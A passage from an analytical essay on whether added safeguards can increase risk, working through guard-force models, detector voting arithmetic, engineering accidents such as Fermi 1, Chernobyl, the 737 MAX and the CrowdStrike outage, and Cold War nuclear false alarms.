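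In the passage that Farnam Street reprints, Sagan assumed that 40 percent of engine failures would destroy all the other engines, compared with about 1 percent in the example above. If engines seldom fail, a second engine then reduces the risk by only about a fifth, and adding a third makes the aircraft more dangerous than it would be with just one engine. Sagan meant this as an illustration, but most of the effect comes from the 40 percent assumption.

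### How many guards?

Sagan's model of guards at a nuclear site depends just as heavily on one assumption. As Bunn describes it, a guard working alone is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points because they rely on one another. If each of *n* guards has effectiveness *e*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Two guards, each 60 percent effective, therefore succeed 84 percent of the time, which is the highest rate for any number of guards. Five guards do worse than one, and six are useless because each one's effectiveness has fallen to zero.

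Bunn then made the 15 percent drop proportional, so each new guard leaves the others with 85 percent of their previous effectiveness. The force's effectiveness now peaks at nearly 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly after that. He also tried a 5 percent proportional drop, and a version in which guards start at 10 percent effectiveness but become more effective as their numbers grow, up to a force of ten.

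| Guards | Sagan: each loses 15 points | Bunn: each loses 15 percent | Bunn: each loses 5 percent | Bunn: each gains 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

Bunn thought a proportional drop more plausible than Sagan's. Many facilities employ large guard forces, so people with experience of guarding them evidently don't believe that guards become useless at six. This is weak evidence, because Sagan's complaint was that managers trusted numbers too much. Bunn had better reasons to think that guards might become more effective as the force grows. Guards at some US nuclear plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. They might stand and fight if they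 had enough colleagues to win. A larger force can also assign two people to any post where one traitor could cause a catastrophe. If three attackers arrive, one traitor is a serious problem for a force of five but much less of one for a force of twenty.

Bunn also added to Sagan's side of the argument. Managers who need more guards quickly may make existing guards work longer hours, skimp on background checks or hold down pay. He cited some evidence that all three had happened at some US plants after September 11.

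Finding out which of these effects is stronger requires measuring the curve. Real attacks are too rare for this, but US nuclear sites already stage mock attacks in which both sides carry equipment similar to that used in laser tag. Bunn suggested using these exercises to compare forces of different sizes. However, the guards know when an exercise is happening, so they are unlikely to slack off as they might on an ordinary night. The exercises would therefore be better at showing whether extra guards help in a fight than whether guards are paying attention when one starts.

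Any measurement of a guard force's effectiveness also has to specify the attack. A force that can almost certainly defeat three attackers may be helpless against ten. Once the force reaches a certain size, more guards may add nothing against three attackers but a great deal against ten. A single percentage for effectiveness doesn't show this difference.

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan later warned managers not to assume that more guards automatically bring more security. In one database, guards were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry. An article from CISAC, Sagan's research center at Stanford, *Insiders pose highest risk to nuclear security*, reports their finding that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. A traitor among the guards is therefore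 a realistic worry, but the model also needs the chance that one more guard will be a traitor and the number of thefts that guards prevented, and these figures include neither.

### A simulation with managers in it

The formulas for guards leave out the managers who decide how many to hire, but Ghaffarzadegan's simulation includes them. At the start, the site needs ten guards and has eight. Managers hire more whenever they perceive less security than they want, but hiring takes about three months and their perceptions lag about six months behind events.

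Ghaffarzadegan represented common-mode error as infiltration. The site can properly supervise only ten guards. If it employs twelve, the chance that any one of them is working for the attackers rises from 0.05 percent to 1 percent. Infiltrators strengthen the attackers, security falls, and the managers respond by hiring more guards. Security improves for a while and then declines.

This result supports Sagan's first hypothesis, but it depends on strong assumptions. The equations give an average of 0.12 infiltrators in a force of twelve, which is enough to more than double the attackers' power. If infiltrators had a weaker effect, hiring more guards might have helped.

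Shirking had a milder effect. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that guards are 70 percent effective when the force is a fifth larger than necessary, and at least 55 percent effective however large it grows. On these figures, twelve guards provide less security than ten, and it takes eighteen to provide more. Managers who keep hiring eventually get the security they want, so shirking alone wasted guards but did not make the system backfire. Sagan's formula has no such minimum, which is why it predicts collapse. When Ghaffarzadegan combined shirking with infiltration, security fell further, because managers hired extra guards to make up for the idle ones and so let in more infiltrators. He counted this as support for Sagan's second hypothesis.

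The simulation did not support the overcompensation hypothesis. Managers who felt secure started more risky projects, but they cut back when security fell, which reduced the damage from infiltration. The site still became vulnerable in the long run, even if the attackers were weak at first.

Ghaffarzadegan then let the modeled site improve its supervision as it hired more guards, and security no longer collapsed. In this model, adding guards is dangerous mainly when supervision doesn't increase with them. Whether this is true of real sites depends on the same unmeasured quantities as before.

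### Voting between channels

A safeguard can miss a danger, or it can act when there is none, which is called a spurious activation. Designers who use several detectors can trade one error against the other by choosing how many detectors must agree before the safeguard acts. Von Neumann's majority vote is one such rule, and the encyclopedia article *Redundancy (engineering)* describes its use among three channels in aircraft controls.

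Suppose each detector misses 1 percent of real dangers and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of safe days, and the detectors err independently.

| Rule for acting | Real dangers missed | Safe days with a spurious activation |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two | 2% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A system that acts when either of two detectors signals danger catches nearly every danger, but it has twice as many spurious activations as a system with one detector. Requiring both detectors to agree prevents nearly all spurious activations but doubles the number of missed dangers. Requiring two out of three to agree greatly reduces both kinds of error, which is why this arrangement is popular, although it requires an extra detector and a way to count the votes.

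Shared faults reduce these advantages. If 10 percent of each detector's misses are common to all of them, the either-of-two rule misses about 0.11 percent of dangers and the two-of-three rule about 0.12 percent. The third detector then mainly prevents spurious activations, and it can't do that if the false alarms also share a cause. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates describe a test flight on which a system for preventing stalls operated close to the ground, just after takeoff. The system had two channels, but someone had set up a switch incorrectly in each.

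The best rule depends on how common real dangers are and how much harm a spurious activation does. If 1 day in 100 is dangerous, adding a second detector and letting either one trigger the safeguard causes about 100 more spurious activations for each missed danger it prevents. The second detector then raises total harm if a spurious activation does more than about a hundredth of the harm of a missed danger. A false alarm from a household smoke detector almost certainly does less harm than that, but needlessly shutting down an engine in flight or blocking an AI system's answer to a medical question could do more. When dangers are rarer, the second detector adds more spurious activations for each missed danger it prevents, about 10,000 if only 1 day in 10,000 is dangerous.

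## Accident investigations: reactors, aircraft and software

Only real accidents show that extra parts do fail in the ways that, according to models, would raise the risk. The Fermi 1 plant's own records are detailed enough to trace one such failure.

### Fermi 1: a defense against meltdown

Late in the design of the Fermi 1 reactor, the designers added a cone to spread out the fuel if the core melted. Without it, molten fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel in a mass large enough to restart the chain reaction (Lochbaum 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*). The designers covered the cone with zirconium, which melts at a higher temperature than steel. The covering consisted of six triangular plates, each about a millimeter thick (Costello 1968, *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*). Screws held the plates to the cone, directly in the path of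 the liquid sodium that flowed up to cool the core.

In June 1966 sensors indicated that sodium was leaving some fuel assemblies 20 to 25 percent hotter than the rest. By August the difference was 40 to 47 percent. Workers moved four assemblies to other positions to find out whether the fuel or the sensors were causing the high readings. The test could rule out the fuel, but if a reading stayed high in the same position, the cause could be either a bad sensor or a blocked channel.

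The operators restarted the reactor on October 4. By the next afternoon it had reached about 15 percent of full power, some temperatures were still too high, and the control rods were farther out than they should have been. Then radiation alarms sounded, dampers automatically closed off the building's ventilation, and the operators shut the reactor down. A loose plate, itself a safeguard, had cut off about 97 percent of the coolant to two assemblies, and parts of both had melted. The NRC's *Fermi, Unit 1* records no abnormal release to the environment, so several of the plant's other safeguards worked.

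Investigators took more than two years to find the likely cause. Press reports blamed a beer can left behind by builders. In September 1967 investigators saw a piece of metal under the core, and in March 1968 they pulled it out through a coolant pipe and confirmed that it was zirconium. They believed it had caused the damage. That November, after draining the sodium, they found a second loose plate. Costello (1969) judged the second plate more likely to have blocked the flow because it was flatter.

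The owners removed the remaining plates and did not replace them. According to Lochbaum, they had concluded that a complete loss of coolant flow, the accident the plates were meant for, was impossible. If they were right, the plates removed no risk, and any risk they added made the reactor less safe. Fermi 1 therefore supports the claim that a safeguard can raise total risk, which a single accident can seldom do. This inference depends on the accident being impossible, and the engineers had some reason to doubt that after spending two years identifying a loose plate.

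Before restarting the reactor in 1970, the Fermi 1 team fitted guards at the fuel inlets and installed new equipment to detect damaged fuel. They did not decide that the reactor had too many safeguards. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) agreed that the guards made the plant safer. Tashimo (1970), in *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work*, also mentions an analyzer for detecting malfunctions. According to Touran (2022), this analyzer was a computer that was meant to check the reactor every five seconds and alert operators to small deviations.

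### Chernobyl: a safety test and a faulty shutdown system

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the cooling pumps still need electricity. The Chernobyl plant had diesel generators for this, but they took time to start. Engineers wanted to know whether the turbine could power the pumps in the meantime, since it would keep spinning for a while after its steam supply stopped. On April 26, 1986, staff at Unit 4 tested this, and the reactor exploded.

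Two safeguards may have contributed to the Chernobyl accident, the test itself and the emergency shutdown system. The main source on both is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, in which an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised its 1986 report. The 1986 report had relied on Soviet experts, who blamed the operators almost entirely. INSAG-7 put more weight on the reactor's design.

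In this type of reactor, steam could speed up the chain reaction because it absorbs far fewer of the neutrons that sustain the reaction than water does. More heat made more steam, which could make still more heat. Other effects normally limited this feedback but failed to do so that night.

The test plan called for 700 megawatts of heat. Power fell to 30 megawatts, for reasons that remain unclear, and the operators could raise it only to 200. They ran the test anyway, with almost all the control rods withdrawn. The slowing turbine powered four of the eight main pumps, so the flow of water fell and the amount of steam rose.

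The shutdown signal then sent the rods into the core, a process that took 18 seconds to complete. Each rod had a length of graphite below its neutron-absorbing section. The graphite was meant to make the rod more effective by keeping water out of the space the absorber left when it was withdrawn. But when a rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 meters of water remained beneath the graphite. As the rod moved down, the graphite displaced that water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up.

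The IAEA group thought the shutdown system's rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor" in the explosion. Analysts had found it hard to reproduce the surge from steam alone, and adding the effect of the rods was enough to explain it. But the group also concluded that nobody knows for certain what started the surge. A failing pump or a burst fuel channel could have set off nearly the same accident, although one Soviet commission cited studies that found the pumps had kept working. The group asked whether it mattered which weakness was responsible. Someone repairing the reactors must fix them all anyway, but the question matters here because if something else had already doomed the reactor, the rods only made the accident worse.

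The role of the test is clearer, because without it the reactor would not have been in such an unstable state that night. Writing in 1987, Nichols and Wildavsky used Chernobyl in *Nuclear Power Regulation* as their most vivid example of the danger in safety testing. They emphasized that the staff had disabled automatic shutdown and emergency cooling systems to run the test. INSAG-7 weakens that part of their case. It found that disabling the emergency cooling made no difference, and that one of the disabled shutdown signals, if left active, might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier, since it would have sent in the same rods.

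It is also unclear whether the test would have done any harm if run as planned. When the staff could not reach the intended power, they changed the test conditions on the spot, a decision INSAG-7 severely criticized. The test caused the accident in the sense that matters for the first of the three claims, but it is weak evidence about tests that staff stop when they cannot follow the plan.

Testing can carry a risk even when everyone follows the plan, and regulators sometimes weigh that risk beforehand. Nichols and Wildavsky describe a Florida utility that offered to start its backup diesel engines whenever the power grid was under strain, to make sure they would run. The NRC's staff decided against requiring this because running the engines without a load could make them less reliable in an emergency.

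No one would propose running a reactor without a shutdown system, so the realistic comparison is with a better-designed one. Engineers knew what was wrong with this one. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the effect of the rods in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes but never made them, apparently because people widely believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

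### Boeing 737 MAX: acting on one sensor

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them farther forward. When the wings met the air at a steep angle, the engine casings produced extra lift, which made it too easy for pilots to raise the nose further. Certification rules require the controls to feel heavier as an aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the angle was too steep.

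An early version of MCAS acted only if the aircraft was also pulling high g-forces, so it needed two different measurements. Boeing dropped this condition when it extended MCAS to slower flight, and let the software move the tail about four times as far. MCAS now relied on one angle sensor, although the aircraft had two, and it could act again seconds after the pilots corrected it. Boeing expected pilots to recognize the problem quickly and cut power to the motor that moved the tail, but it left MCAS out of their manuals.

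On October 29, 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. The false reading set off MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

This was the most dangerous kind of spurious activation, and both crashes clearly pass the test. Without MCAS, a bad sensor would still have produced a false stall warning and confusing instruments, but nothing would have forced the nose down. Boeing could not simply have left MCAS out, because it needed some way to meet the handling rule, but it could have used a safer version or changed the shape of the aircraft.

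The risk that MCAS was meant to reduce may also have been small. When European regulators cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in January 2021, they said it had been stable in their flight tests even without MCAS. If that is right, the original version of MCAS almost certainly made the aircraft more dangerous.

Since the repair, MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot overpower the pilots. If the sensors disagree, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which one, a problem Downer identified in redundancy management. The solution is easy in this case because the aircraft can fly without MCAS, so the software switches itself off.

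### CrowdStrike: the same fault everywhere at once

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that many large organizations install on all their computers. Falcon runs in the innermost part of the operating system, where it can detect attacks that would be hard to detect from elsewhere. An error there can crash the whole machine.

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its security software new instructions for recognizing a technique that attackers had begun to use. The instructions referred to 21 pieces of input, but the software supplied only 20. When it looked for the missing one, it read a part of memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. The program CrowdStrike used to check updates also had a bug and missed the error. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft. Many crashed again each time they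 restarted, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

The outage would not have happened without the safeguard. It was also an unusually large common-cause failure. A spare server in another city did not help a company if both servers ran Falcon, because the update reached both within minutes.

The July 2024 outage does not settle whether CrowdStrike's software has done more harm than good. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The White House estimated the damage from NotPetya, a single cyberattack in 2017, at about $10 billion. Security software would not have to stop many such attacks to make up for the outage, but nobody knows how many it has stopped. CrowdStrike kept the product and began releasing these updates in stages,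 which limits the damage from a bad one but leaves some customers unprotected for longer against a new attack.

### Ariane 5 and Kegworth: backups that did not help

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on June 4, 1996. It carried two identical navigation computers so that the second could take over if the first failed. Their software came from the slower Ariane 4. When the new rocket's sideways velocity produced a number too large for the memory the software allotted it, both computers shut down within a fraction of a second of each other. The main computer then processed an error message as flight data and swung the engines hard to one side.

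The backup did not help, but it did no harm either, since a single navigation computer would have failed in the same way. As with the Mars Polar Lander, a second copy of the software offered no protection against a design error.

Another safeguard on the rocket did do harm. The designers had specified that a navigation computer should shut down whenever it detected an error of this kind. That made sense if errors came from broken hardware, because a working backup could take over. The inquiry board pointed out that the computers could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's position, and that the decision to shut down proved fatal. The failed calculation was not needed after liftoff, and without the shutdown rule the rocket might have flown on. Popular accounts of the accident usually mention only the number that was too large.

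At Kegworth in 1989, the pilots misjudged which engine had failed and shut down the working one, which was their backup. A fan blade had broken in the left engine, causing vibration and smoke in the cabin. The pilots throttled back the right engine. By coincidence the left one then ran more smoothly, because disconnecting the automatic throttle had stopped it from surging. They took this as confirmation and shut the right engine down. The left engine failed on the approach to the airport, when they needed more power from it. The aircraft crashed beside a motorway, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

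The cockpit had a vibration gauge for each engine, and the left one gave a correct warning, but the dials were small and pilots had learned to distrust such gauges on older aircraft. Neither the gauges nor the second engine caused the crash, because an aircraft with only the damaged engine would have been no better off. The procedure for shutting down a damaged engine arguably did the harm, but only because the pilots applied it to the healthy one. Kegworth is better evidence of how people read instruments under pressure than of the danger of adding them.

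### Sorting the cases

| Safeguard | Would the accident have happened without it? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi 1: zirconium plates | No | A part broke off and blocked the coolant |
| Chernobyl: power test | Almost certainly not that night | It put the reactor in an unstable state |
| Chernobyl: shutdown rods | Uncertain | They acted on a real danger and at first increased it |
| 737 MAX: MCAS | No | It acted when there was no danger |
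| CrowdStrike: Falcon | No | One faulty update crashed the computers it protected |
| Ariane 5: backup computer | Yes | It shared the fault of the first |
| Ariane 5: shutdown rule | Possibly not | It treated a design error as a breakdown |
| Kegworth: second engine | Yes | The crew shut it down by mistake |

The physical causes have little in common, but most of the harmful safeguards could directly affect the thing they protected. The plates sat in the coolant, the rods moved through the core, MCAS controlled the tail and Falcon ran inside the operating system. A gauge that only reports can mislead people or be ignored, but it can't itself crash an aircraft. This suggests asking how much damage a new safeguard could do if it acted wrongly, which depends more on what it can affect than on how many safeguards are already in place.

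The table omits other mechanisms because their harm is usually less visible. Safeguards can conflict, as when an air traffic controller and an automatic warning system gave opposite orders before the Überlingen collision of 2002. Nichols and Wildavsky collected less dramatic examples from nuclear plants. Insulation that protects workers from hot pipes also hides cracks from inspectors. Security checks delayed experts trying to enter Three Mile Island during the accident. Supports added to protect pipes from earthquakes make them more rigid, which puts them under greater strain each time the reactor heats up or cools down, and this happens far more often than earthquakes do. One inspector complained that the number of devices steadying the pipes had grown from four to 4,000 or 5,000.

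These accidents give less support to Perrow's view that nobody can foresee the important failures. The rod problem at Chernobyl had been known for three years. Relying on a single sensor is a well-known design error, and releasing the CrowdStrike update to a small group first would have exposed the fault. Lochbaum argues that reviewers at Fermi 1 could have avoided the accident by asking what would happen if a plate came loose. His argument relies partly on hindsight, because a reactor has thousands of parts that might come loose. Still, most of these safeguards failed in ways that ordinary engineering practice is meant to catch, which is a stronger reason to review safeguards as strictly as the equipment they protect than to stop adding them.

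### The accidents nobody investigated

Inquiries examine accidents, so they leave out cases where safeguards worked, such as the emergency shutdowns that went smoothly at other Soviet reactors or an attack that Falcon blocked. Of the eight safeguards in the table, five did or may have done harm, two made no difference and one remains in doubt. Because the sample is biased, these proportions can't be generalized to all safeguards.

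Retelling the same accident makes the bias worse. Perrow's book, the work of his critics and Lochbaum's posts all include the memorable story of a reactor damaged by its own protection against meltdown, but they all describe a single accident.

Investigators can sometimes learn more by estimating how often a fault would recur. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA calculated that the 737 MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing left MCAS as it was. The FAA could make this estimate without waiting for more crashes, but the figure includes only the risk MCAS added and does not subtract any risk it removed.

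The sample also leaves out harm that stopped short of disaster. The night before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same faulty sensor, and MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down. An off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew work out what to do. They cut power to the tail motor and landed safely in Jakarta. The airline sent the aircraft out again the next morning. If it had not crashed, few people outside the airline would have heard of the earlier flight.

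## Cold War archives: nuclear weapons and false warnings of attack

Few people outside an organization hear about its near misses. But the US military wrote detailed reports on many of its near misses involving nuclear weapons, and researchers have since persuaded it to release some of them. The reports often identify both the safeguard that caused the problem and the one that kept it from getting worse.

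### Always and never

Governments want a nuclear weapon to explode whenever they order it to and never at any other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma", according to a passage by Sagan that Milan reprints in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. The two demands often conflict. For example, a lock that keeps a rogue officer from arming a bomb may also delay a loyal crew ordered to use it.

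At first, crews kept a bomb's nuclear material apart from its explosives until they needed the weapon, which made an accidental nuclear explosion almost impossible. In the late 1950s the United States introduced sealed bombs that were always ready, so safety came to depend on pins and switches. In a 1959 study, Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). In the late 1960s officials set a limit of one in a million per year on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion anywhere in an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more. But by the mid-1970s Sandia's engineers had found that they could not calculate how unsafe a weapon would be in some kinds of accident, so nobody could show that the arsenal met the limit.

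The "always" demand also led to safeguards such as warning radars, backup communications and bombers that stayed in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. These protected the country against an enemy attack, but several also created ways for a war to start by mistake.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified archives to test the views of pessimists about accidents, such as Perrow, against those of the optimists of high reliability theory. Nuclear weapons were a hard test for the pessimists because the safety record looked excellent and the armed forces had the money, discipline and motive to maintain it. If safeguards caused dangerous incidents even there, they probably do so in less careful organizations too. The test is somewhat lopsided because every near miss in the archives seems to favor the pessimists, though an optimist can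 reply that somebody caught each one.

### Thule: a bomber guarding a radar

The US radar at Thule in Greenland watched for Soviet missiles. It was not always right. In October 1960 it detected the rising moon, and the warning system reported a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty, according to Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*. A sudden silence from Thule was also worrying, because a Soviet attack might begin by destroying the radar. By 1968 the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the warning system from Colorado, had three ways to find out what had happened there. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation lists them in a collection of false alarms based largely on Sagan's book:

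1. NORAD had a direct radio link to the base.
2. A "bomb alarm" at the base showed green at command posts when all was well, yellow if the sensor lost contact, and red if it detected the flash of a nuclear explosion.
3. A B-52 bomber flying near the base could relay messages by radio.

The bomb alarm had been in service since September 1962, with sensors at 98 places in the continental United States and at two radar sites, one at Thule and one in Alaska, according to a NORAD history. The bomber was on airborne alert and carried four hydrogen bombs.

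On January 21, 1968, the bomber caught fire. PS Audio's review of Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* attributes the fire to rubber cushions left over a hot-air vent. The crew bailed out before they could report to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and missiles. The empty aircraft flew over the base and hit the ice about seven miles away. The ordinary explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

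The crash cut off only the third source. NORAD could still have learned by direct radio that the base was intact. If the bomber had hit the base, both radio links might have gone dead, and the bomb alarm should then have turned yellow. But it could have wrongly turned red instead. Two bomb alarms in different cities did so during a power failure in the northeastern United States in November 1965, and the government's emergency planning office went on full alert.

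A nuclear explosion would have been far worse, and the designers could not yet guarantee that a bomb would not produce one if its ordinary explosives went off by accident. If one of the four bombs had caused a nuclear explosion near enough to the base, the alarm would have shown red and both radio links would have gone silent, just as they would after a Soviet strike. The three sources were supposed to check one another, but one of them, the bomber, carried bombs that could make all three falsely indicate an attack. Officials in Washington might not have thought of an accident, because the map of bomber routes that the president had approved showed no flights near Thule.

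Sandia had warned in its 1959 study that people might mistake an accident for the "opening round of an unannounced nuclear war". The general danger was therefore known, but apparently nobody considered it in the case of a bomber that was watching a radar. A simple remedy would have been to relay the radio messages from an aircraft without hydrogen bombs. The United States ended airborne alert the day after the crash, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*.

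Wentworth writes that a late friend who had worked at Thule said the crash did cause a false warning. According to the friend, the bomber cut the bomb alarm's cable, and SAC believed for a time that the base had been destroyed. This is weak evidence against the usual account because the story is second-hand, the friend said he had erased his recordings, and the story puts the crash just offshore rather than seven miles away.

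### November 1961: when the backup lines went dead

Six years before the crash, a bomber near Thule had helped end a false alarm, as commanders hoped it would. On the night of November 24, 1961, SAC's headquarters in Nebraska lost contact with the Thule radar. An officer tried to call NORAD and found that line dead too. SAC had several lines, supposedly on separate routes, so a simultaneous failure seemed very unlikely unless the Soviet Union had attacked. Bomber crews across the country started their engines and waited for orders. Then a B-52 flying near Thule reached the radar station by radio and learned that there had been no attack.

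All the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation says a motor there overheated. The Union of Concerned Scientists attributes the failure to a single AT&T switch, and adds that the company had assured the government the circuits were redundant. The two accounts may describe the same breakdown, and in either case it was a common-cause failure.

Two lines with a shared fault are normally no worse than a single line, as with the two alarm clocks in one socket. Here they were worse, because SAC's confidence in the backups changed how it interpreted the silence. Suppose that each of two lines fails on 1 night in 1,000, and that the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000. If the lines fail independently, both will fail on only 1 night in a million, so a double failure is ten times as likely to come from an attack as from coincidence. But if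 a shared fault, such as a broken relay station, disables both lines on 1 night in 10,000, that fault is ten times as likely as an attack to be the cause. SAC's reasoning was sensible, but it wrongly believed that its lines were independent. With a single line, an officer would probably have suspected the telephone company first.

### The Cuban missile crisis: a bear and a test tape

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, US forces went to DEFCON 3, a raised state of readiness. Around midnight on October 25, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which automatically triggered alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error made the alarm sound the signal for fighters armed with nuclear missiles to take off. The pilots knew there would be no practice alerts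 during DEFCON 3, so they believed World War III had begun.

The intruder was a bear. Officers at Volk Field contacted Duluth and discovered the mistake as the aircraft were starting down the runway. A car raced out from the command center and signaled them to stop.

The linked alarm was the safeguard at fault. It would have helped if saboteurs had attacked several bases at once, but it spread one guard's mistake as quickly as it would have spread a real warning. The ban on drills made matters worse because it ruled out a drill, the most likely innocent explanation for the alarm. The danger was that pilots who thought they were at war would be carrying nuclear weapons while American bombers were also in the air. Their takeoff would not have been an attack on the Soviet Union, since these fighters were meant to intercept Soviet bombers.

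Three days later, just before 9 a.m., radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile was about to land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. They had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Other radars that should have been able to contradict the report were not operating. The office that normally told the operators about passing satellites had been assigned other work because of the crisis.

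The alarm ended when NORAD learned that nothing had exploded at 9:02. The bomb alarm network, then eight weeks old, was built to report whether a bomb had gone off. But that information would come too late for a country that planned to fire its own missiles before the enemy's arrived.

That afternoon a radar that had just entered service at Laredo, Texas, mistook a satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD thought the report came from Moorestown and therefore considered it more reliable. The added radar had given NORAD more coverage, but also another source of false reports and some doubt about which site had sent a report.

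### November 1979: a test enters the live system

On November 9, 1979, seventeen years after Moorestown, another test caused a much larger alarm. Screens at NORAD, SAC and two Pentagon command posts showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the radar and satellite data, found that no missiles had been detected, and ended the alert after about six minutes.

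The attack shown on the screens was a simulation that NORAD was using to test its computers. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this account a distortion, because the test software had passed into the live display and nobody could explain how. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

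NORAD had recognized the danger of testing on a computer connected to the live system and had asked for a separate one, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alert, the military built a test center at another site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The case fits Perrow's theory only in part, because NORAD had foreseen that simulated data might reach the live system, though nobody had foreseen how.

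Sources also disagree about how seriously officers took the warning. NORAD staff told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought almost from the start that it was very probably false. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive posting, 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens and eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. These accounts are hard to reconcile with each other or with an alert that lasted six minutes.

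Sources disagree about the date of the best-known story about the false alerts. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, recalled a call at three in the morning that reported 2,200 Soviet missiles. He was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, and the Arms Control Association dates it to June 3, 1980. June seems more likely, because the June alert began before 2:30 a.m. and showed about 2,200 missiles, whereas the November alert began at 8:50 a.m.

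### June 1980: the line check that looked like an attack

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. Each had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. In the early hours of June 3, 1980, a computer that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) traced the fault to a failed chip. Officials separately said the chip cost 46 cents.

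SAC's screen showed 2 missiles and then 200. NORAD's screen showed none, because its data arrived by another route, and NORAD had no display showing what it was sending to everyone else. Within two minutes SAC told its bomber crews to start their engines. The command posts soon doubted the warning, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers made no sense, and the attack shown on screen varied from post to post.

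The duty officer at the Pentagon then called a threat assessment conference, a formal meeting of senior officers, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Standard procedure for such a conference required the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post. As a result, that aircraft also took off, after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

Borning says the alert lasted just over three minutes. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo that Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent to Carter within days of the alert, gives a minute-by-minute account covering about half an hour. The memo is probably right about the length.

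After the first alert, NORAD added a program to catch the error and kept running the system the same way to try to find the cause. On June 6 the error returned, the new program failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD had in effect run a test on the live system only seven months after an earlier test had leaked into it. Hart and Goldwater say the test reproduced the fault, but Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again.

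The line check caused these alerts, but without it the fault might have stayed hidden until it garbled a real warning from NORAD. The danger came from the check's format, so NORAD later changed the message to report only the state of the line. This kept the benefit and removed most of the danger. New instructions also required SAC's duty officers, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warnings with direct data from the sensors before alerting the crews.

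### Goldsboro: the switch that held

The best evidence for adding safeguards comes from an accident with nuclear bombs. On January 24, 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. Each could have exploded with the force of about four million tons of TNT.

Each bomb had a safety pin, set horizontally so that it would not slip out when the bomb fell. The crew could pull the pin out with a cord that ran to the cockpit. As the aircraft twisted apart, the cord pulled the pin from one bomb, and the bomb began to behave as if the crew had dropped it on a target. A generator supplied power, pressure switches responded to the fall, the parachute opened and a timer ran. When the bomb hit the ground, it sent the signal to fire. One switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit and had left on "safe", stopped the signal.

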